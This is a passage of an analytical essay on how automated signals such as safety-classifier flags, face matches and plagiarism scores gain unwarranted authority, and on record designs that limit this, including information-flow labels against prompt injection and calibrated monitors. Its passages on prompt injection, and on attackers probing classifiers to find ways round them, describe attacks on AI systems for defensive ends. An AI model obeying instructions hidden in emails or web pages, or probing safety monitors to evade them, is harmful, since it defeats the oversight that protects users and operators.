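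In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make more automated decisions lawful, but a decisive score would still count as a decision rather than advice. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied since November 2026, lets consumers request human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

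### A refusal as evidence of a flaw

An output can also gain authority when people use it in a way its makers never intended. In *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike proposes using the safeguards on AI models to find weaknesses in software. If a model refuses to work on a piece of code because the result might help an attacker, the refusal may be a hint that the code contains a flaw.

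Treating a model's refusal as a hint of a vulnerability is a reasonable way to choose which code an engineer should read first. But a safeguard estimates whether a request is dangerous, not whether the code is defective. Harmless code that handles passwords might trigger a refusal, while a serious flaw in dull-looking code might not. CrowdStrike's users would need to know how often a model refuses flawed code and how often it refuses sound code. Until someone measures this, a report should not record a refusal as a vulnerability. The hint would also change whenever the developer adjusted the safeguards, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

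### Bad investigations and bad incentives

Many of the wrongful arrests look like ordinary police failures. Fortune (2025) reports that in the eight cases the Post investigated, police failed to check alibis in six, did not collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. When police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, they had DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Mistaken witnesses were a problem long before facial recognition. They contributed to 986 of the wrongful convictions that have ended in exoneration in the US since 1989, more than a quarter of the total.

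This explains why nobody caught the errors, but not why these particular people became suspects. Gatlin had no apparent connection to the crime scene, and Dillon lived hundreds of miles away. Without searching a large database, the police would probably never have heard of either man. It is harder to say whether the number made officers less careful, as research on automation bias would predict. A test could compare how the same officers handle face matches and anonymous tips of similar quality. If they check the tips just as poorly, the software supplies bad leads but has no special authority.

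Incentives matter too. The three institutions below had written caveats but did not provide for the work those caveats required. At the University of Melbourne, staff may not treat a Turnitin score as sufficient proof of misconduct, but a tutor told the student union, UMSU, that tutors are paid for only 30 minutes per essay. An investigation can easily take longer. At Australian Catholic University, staff blamed delays on the number of referrals and a lack of personnel. The Jacksonville Beach police rules required officers to make their own identification but, according to Dillon's complaint, did not specify what evidence they needed before applying for a warrant.

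### The cases that leave no record

These records consist mostly of cases that went wrong and that someone then contested, so they cannot show how often advisory outputs are misused. A facial recognition match that produces a sound case rarely becomes a news story about facial recognition. Police do use the technology successfully. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators backed up their matches with phone location data and social media posts, and the wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

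The Post's figure of 15 departments out of 23 has the same limitation. The reporters identified 75 departments that used the software. Only 40 shared records of arrests, and 17 of those gave too little detail to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. The figure covers only the departments with the best records, which may be more careful than the rest or may have lapses that are easier to find. It also counts departments rather than arrests, so a department with one bad arrest among hundreds of good ones would be among the 15.

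Mistakes also go unrecorded. Dillon's complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States, but when the Post investigated, only seven states explicitly required by law that the use of facial recognition be disclosed. A defendant who doesn't know about a match can't challenge it. One of the four people arrested in the Florence cases pleaded guilty, which may mean that the software was right or that he preferred a plea to a trial.

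The *Casework Note* from the OIA, the student ombudsman, likewise describes the number of complaints about AI and misconduct as low. Some students accept the penalty because they did use AI. In one published case, the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted using AI in an oral examination. Others may accept the penalty because an appeal is more trouble. The professor at Adelphi had recommended only a three-hour course for Newby, but clearing Newby's record took a lawsuit and more than a year.

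## Designs that preserve a signal's standing

Adelphi University recorded a finding of responsibility against Orion Newby, although his professor had meant only to report a suspicion. A better record would have labelled the report a suspicion and limited what the integrity office could do with it. Engineers have proposed several designs that do this for automated signals, and other fields have used similar designs for decades.

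The table grades the evidence for each design. None of the tests used provisional harm flags, so even the best evidence comes from related tasks.

| Design | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Verification status in its own field | Tested in AI systems, in a partial form with mixed results |
| Integrity labels | Tested in AI systems, against hidden instructions |
| A list of what each result derives from | Tested in AI systems, mostly in simulations |
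| A second stage that examines something new | Tested in AI systems |
| Separate calibration of each stage | Tested in AI systems, on exam questions and tool calls |
| Actions matched to standing | Only proposed as a fixed rule for flags |
| Expiry of old flags | Tested elsewhere, on credit records |
| Stated reasons and appeal | Tested elsewhere, on an online forum |
| A graded vocabulary for signals | Used elsewhere, in drug safety |

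### A status field that travels with the claim

In the experiments on chains of language models, the word "unverified" often disappeared when a model rewrote the sentence containing it. One remedy is to store the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim and have the next stage's software read that field directly. Yibo Hu recommends this in *Silence Is Endorsement* but did not build such a system.

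Hu did test a weaker version, in which the field was part of the text a model summarized. The model summarized text about 40 risky actions once, with each action's status written as ordinary prose, as a field in JSON (a common data format) or as bracketed tags. Two stronger models then judged whether each summary still tied the status to the claim. Where the two judges differed, the table gives both results.

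| Summarizer | Prose | JSON field | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23% to 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 25% | 85% to 88% | 35% to 42% |

Llama preserved the prose but lost the structured status field, while Qwen did the opposite. A structured format therefore doesn't protect a claim's status if a model can rewrite it. Software has to keep the field out of the summarizer's input and attach it to the finished summary. This is simple when one claim becomes one summary sentence, but if a summary merges five claims with different statuses into one sentence, the system needs a rule for choosing that sentence's status.

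A single status may also be too crude. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives each stored claim one status for its evidence and separate marks for conflicting evidence, staleness and withheld information. A gate checks these before an agent makes a statement about its own past. The design comes with 24 cases for testing an implementation, but it has not yet been tested in a complete agent.

### Labels that only a logged step can raise

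A status field records what someone has checked. An integrity label also restricts how that status can change. Processing can lower it, but only an explicit, logged decision can raise it.

Kenneth Biba worked out the theory for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Every program and every file has an integrity level. One version of the model, the low-water mark policy, has two main rules:

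1. When a program reads a file with a lower level than its own, the program's level drops to that of the file.
2. A program may change only files at or below its current level.

Biba proved that under these rules, information can never end up in a file with a higher level than the one it started in, no matter how many programs and files it passes through. If a safety chain followed the same rules, a summary of an unverified flag would remain unverified however many models rewrote it.

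Biba also described the main drawback. A program that reads one low-integrity file drops to a lower level and can't change the files it needs for its work until it is restarted. If the levels of files can fall too, careless use eventually lowers everything to the lowest level. *Trident* (2026) calls the modern form of this problem label creep. If nearly every conversation contains something unverified, nearly every result will have the lowest label, and the label will no longer help tell results apart.

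Another of Biba's variants suits safety screening better because it blocks nothing, and a guard model has to read weak flags. For each file, the system records the lowest level of any information that could have shaped it, and an operator can check that record before taking a severe action.

Developers of AI agents have revived these ideas, under the name information-flow control, to stop prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels all the data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is labelled untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending an email, ordinary software checks the labels against a fixed rule, and the wording of the data cannot change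 how the software applies that rule.

FIDES stores untrusted results in closed variables, which the main model can pass on without reading. A separate model without access to tools can extract limited answers from them. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. When Costa and colleagues switched the rules off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so its labels protected the agent only when software enforced them.

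This protection makes agents somewhat less useful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such defences have reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30%. CaMeL, a related system, cannot change its plan in response to what its tools return. FIDES can open a variable and read it, but FIDES then loses its trusted label and is no longer allowed to take some actions.

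Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask the user to raise the trust label of untrusted data by endorsing it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than earlier designs. The researchers assumed that the user would approve every harmless action, so they did not test whether people endorse only what deserves it. A tired reviewer could raise a flag from "unverified" to "confirmed" with one click, and the log would not show whether they had checked it.

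Limiting the scope of an endorsement reduces the damage. In *PerMIT* (2026), a confirmation covers only one exact text for use by one exact tool. A similar rule for flags would stop a system from treating a flag confirmed for a fallback as confirmed for a suspension.

Summaries, too, should be trusted no more than their sources. *SPA* (2026) treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted. *Ground Truth First* (2026) presents a memory system that limits a derived statement to the trust level of its least trusted source. The first outside user to run it on a real mailbox found that summarizing could raise the trust level of other people's claims, and the developers then fixed this.

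Such labels track contamination but don't measure the strength of the evidence. If a hospital confirms the nurse's employment, a statement combining the confirmation with her unverified message still gets the lower label, although it is now better supported. Two independent weak flags also support a claim more strongly than one, but the rule gives the pair the weaker flag's label. An operator therefore needs likelihood ratios as well as labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes the practical difficulty of deciding how finely to divide a model's input, since a single conversation can mix text from many sources.

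### Recording what a result rests on

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a label that was correct when assigned later becomes wrong. In one of its simulated histories, an agent checks a software library, which passes. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that a signing key has been revoked. The library depends on that key through another component, but the user names only the key. When the user later asks the agent to publish the library, an ordinary memory returns the old result, "passed verification", and the agent publishes the library.

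Wang and colleagues' remedy, Tether, gives each result a list of the exact items it derives from. Before the agent reads a result, software follows these lists through the whole memory. If an earlier item in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the software presents the result as unsettled, so the agent checks again.

Agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items whose failure occurred earlier in the chain. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

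Tether needs complete lists of dependencies. When users described the dependencies in a different session from the check, the share of bad items published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Weaker models also missed dependencies when they wrote the lists. In a safety chain, the software that sends each flag from stage to stage can also record the links, so no model has to infer them. If engineers then found a fault in a classifier, the software could mark every risk score built on its flags as unsettled. The Pentagon's agency for human sources could not do the same for material based on an Iraqi source when it discovered that the source was a fabricator.

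The same lists could prevent double counting, though Wang and colleagues did not test this use. If the guard model returns "harmful" after receiving only the classifier's flag, its list contains only that flag, and the queue software can detect that the guard model added no evidence. The keyword rule and the classifier are harder to assess because both list the nurse's newest message but may respond to different features of it, so their flags may be partly independent. The lists can show that evidence was copied, but operators still have to measure whether components share blind spots.

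### A second stage that examines something new

Collecting more evidence is the most direct way to raise a signal's standing. An operator could let a stage upgrade a claim only if that stage has read material no earlier stage read, or has applied a different method with known error rates. This is less strict than the rule Romanchuk and Bondar proposed without experiments, because it lets a tested classifier's result justify an upgrade.

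Three results support the idea. Checks against reference values removed most of the planted errors from a chain of financial reports. Anthropic's probe and text classifier together stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did. The child-welfare workers who corrected faulty scores had heard the original call.

The new material also has to be relevant to the doubt. Shi and colleagues point out that a system should ask the user a question when intent is ambiguous and search again when search results are weak, and that a single confidence score cannot show which is needed. A handoff should therefore include the open question. In the nurse's case, the question is whether she is asking about a patient, and the system could ask her.

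Her answer would be weak evidence, since anyone can claim to have a patient. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of harmless users and 60% of harmful ones give an innocent explanation. Such an answer would multiply the odds of harm by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Her earlier request about the ward rota may be stronger evidence, because she wrote it before she had any reason to persuade anyone.

Extra evidence takes time and computing power to gather, and reviewers can easily comply with a rule that requires it without examining the evidence. If an interface makes a reviewer open the conversation before pressing "confirm", she can still confirm without reading it.

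### Recalibrating each stage

The second stage receives a different mix of cases from the first, so operators have to measure its errors separately. Conformal risk control turns such measurements into a guarantee. An operator chooses the highest acceptable rate α for some error, such as missing an attack, and tries out thresholds on n labelled cases. If a threshold produces m errors, the standard rule accepts it when

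(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the next case, whose outcome is still unknown. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 labelled cases with no errors, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. The method assumes no particular distribution of scores, but it requires labelled and future cases to behave as if they were drawn in random order from the same pool. An attacker who changes tactics violates that condition.

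*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to chains in which each model either answers a question or passes it on. Each stage gets a share of the total error budget and is tested on separate data. If any stage exceeds its share, the cascade is not deployed and a fallback policy applies.

The shares add up because the method counts each stage's errors against all questions, including those the stage never answered. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its errors affect 2% of all questions, although 20% of its answers are wrong. An operator who wants to limit total damage needs the 2% figure, but the 20% figure is the relevant one for a person the stage has flagged or a later stage that relies on its verdict.

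All three stages passed their checks on three sets of test questions, but with a total budget of 45% wrong answers. No safety system could accept that, and much lower limits can force a cascade to decline many cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit is α, any method of this kind must decline to answer at least

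(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, provided that each answer counts as simply right or wrong. A model that is wrong 30% of the time would have to pass on at least 26% of its cases to meet a limit of 5%. In a safety chain, people would have to review those cases.

The guarantees also often fail on new data. In the same study, thresholds set on one dataset exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of AI agents' tool calls, suggests measuring how far the traffic has changed and recalibrating before the old threshold exceeds its limit. On tools absent from the calibration data, a single fixed threshold met the limit in 14 of 24 conditions, a single conformal threshold in 12, and separate fixed thresholds for different roles in 19. Using separate thresholds helped more than using the conformal method, which is a reason to calibrate separately on clinical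 questions.

Guard models whose scores are stuck at zero or one have no useful threshold to adjust. For these models, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a prompt that keeps the certified rate of missed attacks below the limit and lets through as many harmless requests as possible.

### Matching the action to the evidence

An operator can list the evidence each action requires and have software enforce the list. In the earlier examples, a minor precaution was worthwhile above a 0.1% chance of harm, and a suspension above about 2%. The software would then block a suspension based on a flag that justified only the precaution, even if a reviewer or another model requested it.

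If more evidence will soon be available, it makes sense to start with a reversible action, as OpenAI does when it pauses an answer during a second check. An irreversible action, such as a report to the police, should wait for that evidence unless the danger is immediate.

FIDES has shown that software can enforce a link between labels and actions, but no published test has measured whether such a link reduces wrongful suspensions. The design can also fail when an action is reversible for the operator but not for other people it affects. A pause does little harm to OpenAI, but the nurse's patient may need treatment before it ends. Small precautions can lead to a harsher measure if the system counts each one towards it.

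### When a flag should expire

A flag can lose its value over time or because of a specific event. Tether handles events such as a revoked key. For a safety flag, the equivalent would be withdrawing the classifier version that raised it. A time limit is cruder, but it also covers changes that nobody has recorded.

Credit records provide evidence on time limits. US law removes personal bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), David Musto found that people's credit scores and borrowing limits rose sharply when the entry disappeared. They later defaulted more often than their scores from before the removal had predicted. The old entry was still informative, so deleting it gave people a fresh start at a cost to lenders.

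Much less is lost when a safety flag expires than when a bankruptcy record does, because the bankruptcy is a verified fact and a typical flag is probably wrong. An attacker could still wait for the flag to expire. A reasonable compromise is to stop using expired flags to trigger actions against the user, but keep them, without the user's name, to measure the detector's performance.

The time limit on a flag should also depend on how long the operator keeps the evidence. Anthropic stores traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days. If a flag remains after the conversation behind it has been deleted, no reviewer can check it and the user cannot effectively dispute it.

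### Stated reasons and appeals

A user who knows why a system acted can supply evidence that no detector has. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and to disclose whether they used automated tools. Online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not use automated tools alone to decide them. Lawmakers wrote the Act for services that host users' content, so it does not clearly cover a private chat with an AI model.

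Giving reasons can also change behaviour. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have another removed later. The study was observational, and moderators may have given explanations more often to users who seemed willing to learn.

An appeal adds evidence only if someone takes a fresh look at the case. In Newby's case, the officer who rejected the appeal had also issued the original decision. Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors, because many people never appeal. Even if half of all appeals succeed, the overall share of wrong decisions could be far above or below half.

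### How drug regulators grade a signal

Drug regulators have a vocabulary for weak evidence that is more developed than anything in AI safety. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to databases such as the EU's EudraVigilance, and software searches for drugs that appear unusually often with a certain reaction. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs (invented numbers):

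(20 / 980) / (500 / 99,500) = 4.1

The ratio compares reports, and the database does not include people who took the drug without trouble, so the ratio does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. A newspaper story about the drug can raise the ratio by prompting more reports.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out what should happen next in Module IX of its *Guideline on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices* (2017):

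1. Detection: software or a reader of the reports notices a possible new link.
2. Validation: experts read the evidence and decide whether it justifies further analysis. They check, for example, whether the drug's leaflet already mentions the reaction.
3. Confirmation: the responsible national authority decides within 30 days whether the EU's drug safety committee should take up the signal.
4. Analysis and prioritisation: the committee considers how urgent the signal is and how much it could affect patients.
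5. Assessment: the committee weighs all the evidence and often asks the manufacturer for more.
6. Recommendation: the committee proposes anything from no action to a new warning or a wider review of the drug.

Most of these terms describe work that people have done, so a reader who knows the scheme can tell how much checking a signal has had. The scheme also provides for precautions before a risk is proven. Authorities can take urgent measures at any step, and companies must report an emerging safety issue within three working days.

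"Confirmed" is an unfortunate exception. In Module IX it means that the committee should investigate the signal, not that the drug causes the reaction, as many outsiders would assume. An AI system that labels a flag "confirmed by a second model" invites the same mistake. "Second model agreed after reading the full conversation" is longer but much harder to misunderstand.

Some evidence suggests that the steps restrain regulators. In July 2023, Iceland's medicines agency raised a signal about suicidal thoughts in people taking semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes or weight loss. The EU committee examined further data and concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link. Despite worldwide press coverage, the signal did not become an official warning in the EU. One case cannot show what regulators would have done without the steps, and nobody has run a controlled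 comparison.

The vocabulary works less well outside the agencies, where researchers can search the same kinds of database and publish what they find without going through the later steps. Mouffak and colleagues (2021) examined such papers in *High Prevalence of Spin Was Found in Pharmacovigilance Studies Using Disproportionality Analyses to Detect Safety Signals*. The grades seem to prevent overstatement mainly where an institution requires each step before the next, which matches the experience with FIDES.

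The full procedure takes months, so it could not handle millions of flags a day. It would suit a small number of severe decisions, such as account bans, and decisions about whether a new pattern of requests is a real threat.

### A full record for the nurse's request

Two existing designs supply most of the fields for a better record. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives each safety claim about an AI component a description, a metric, a value, a link to the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. *MemLineage* (2026) adds the author of an entry, its trust level, the earlier entries it derives from, a timestamp and a digital signature that reveals tampering. The example below combines these fields with limits on use. Its figures are invented but match the earlier examples.

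| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The newest message asks for information that could help someone poison another person |
| Detector | Poisoning classifier, version 4.2 |
| Score | 0.58, with a flag threshold of 0.50; not a probability |
| Measured reliability | 2 of 10,000 checked requests with scores from 0.50 to 0.70 were harmful (0.02%; 95% interval 0.002% to 0.07%) |
| Population | General chat traffic in September 2026; not measured for clinical questions |
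| Material examined | Newest message only |
| Derived from | Message 14, which also triggered the keyword rule |
| Later reading | Guard model read the full conversation: probably clinical, occupation unconfirmed; its error rate is not measured |
| Verification status | Unverified; no person has reviewed it |
| Permitted actions | Answer, log, use for calibration |
| Actions that need new evidence | Fall back, block, count against the account, suspend, report |
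| Expiry | After 30 days, or earlier if the operator withdraws version 4.2 or deletes the conversation |
| If the user objects | State the category and the material examined; a person who did not handle the case reviews it |

If the entry says only "Poisoning, high", the outcome depends on what a reviewer does in forty seconds. If the reviewer confirms it, the nurse's account gets a violation. When the nurse asks about an insulin overdose two weeks later, the system treats her as a repeat offender and may suspend her.

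If the system has the full record, the case may never need to reach the reviewer. The top of the interval, 0.07%, is below the 0.1% at which a minor precaution becomes worthwhile, so the software answers the question and adds no flag to the account. The guard model had recommended human review, but the only uncertainty it listed was her unconfirmed occupation. Most people in the measured population had not confirmed their occupations either, so that uncertainty alone does not justify a stronger action.

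The guard model's reading would also change the outcome for the user who named a victim, a date and a poison. The bare label would have made him look exactly like the nurse, but the reading would quote all three details. Those quotations count as new evidence, so the software could block the answer and put them at the top of an urgent review.

Relying on the full record can let some harmful requests through. In the earlier example, taking no action on scores in this range spared about 45,000 harmless requests per million but missed nine harmful ones. The record also covers only one claim. A question about toxic doses can be a sign that someone is thinking of suicide, and that possibility needs its own detector, record and response.

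### Costs and objections

The most immediate objection is delay, because extra checks slow down answers and experts have to label the cases behind every reliability figure. Checking 10,000 requests at one minute each takes about 167 hours, and the operator must repeat some of it whenever the classifier or the traffic changes. But good records can also save time. Tether's agents made fewer checks because their records showed which old results they could still rely on, and the nurse's record would remove her case from the queue. Labelling is worth the effort for common flags with serious consequences, but hardly for a rare flag that only adds a log entry.

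Detailed records need little storage, since 55,000 flags at two kilobytes each take up 110 megabytes. Privacy is a larger problem, because a record might include the nurse's occupation and her patient's condition. Instead of quotations, an operator can store a pointer to the conversation and a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody has altered the text. When the operator deletes the conversation, the flag should expire too, because its pointer no longer leads to any evidence. In severe cases the evidence has to stay available until an appeal is over, so better protection against error means keeping more personal data.

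Attackers may also learn from the reasons, for example by avoiding a phrase named in a refusal notice. But hiding the reasons gives limited protection if attackers can still tell whether a request succeeded. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) that an attacker who receives only yes-or-no answers can efficiently find a near-best way around some simple classifiers. Modern detectors are more complicated, and disclosing reasons would still speed up the search. A sensible compromise is to disclose the category and the material examined but keep scores, thresholds and trigger phrases secret. A wrongly suspended user needs more detail than someone whose answer was slow, and an independent reviewer could see everything.

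Readers may ignore the labels. Several of the monitors in Hu's experiments approved most risky actions marked "unverified", and intelligence analysts disagreed about what mixed source grades meant. Training and better wording may help, but having software enforce the important limits is a stronger remedy. If the record does not permit suspending an account, the software can block a reviewer from doing so even if she overlooks the words "not measured for clinical questions". Staff under pressure will ask for a way to override these limits. If an override exists, the system should log who used it and on what evidence.

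The hardest objection to answer is that a figure of 0.02% looks more precise than it is. It describes general traffic in one month, and the true figure for clinical questions could be several times higher or lower. The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for wrong labels or changes in what people ask.

Combining figures can make this worse. Zhao suggests that when two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 work together, a conservative rule gives the pair the lower score. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, 0.6 is the best possible result. If the two models fail on entirely different cases, the pair will succeed only 40% of the time.

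An operator who lacks a relevant measurement should enter "not measured" and let the software treat the flag as a reason to look further. For the nurse's question, a few hundred labelled clinical requests would be a start. If there were 300 and none were harmful, the rate of harmful requests would probably be below 1%. That would be enough to rule out a suspension under the 2% threshold, but not to decide whether a minor precaution is worthwhile.
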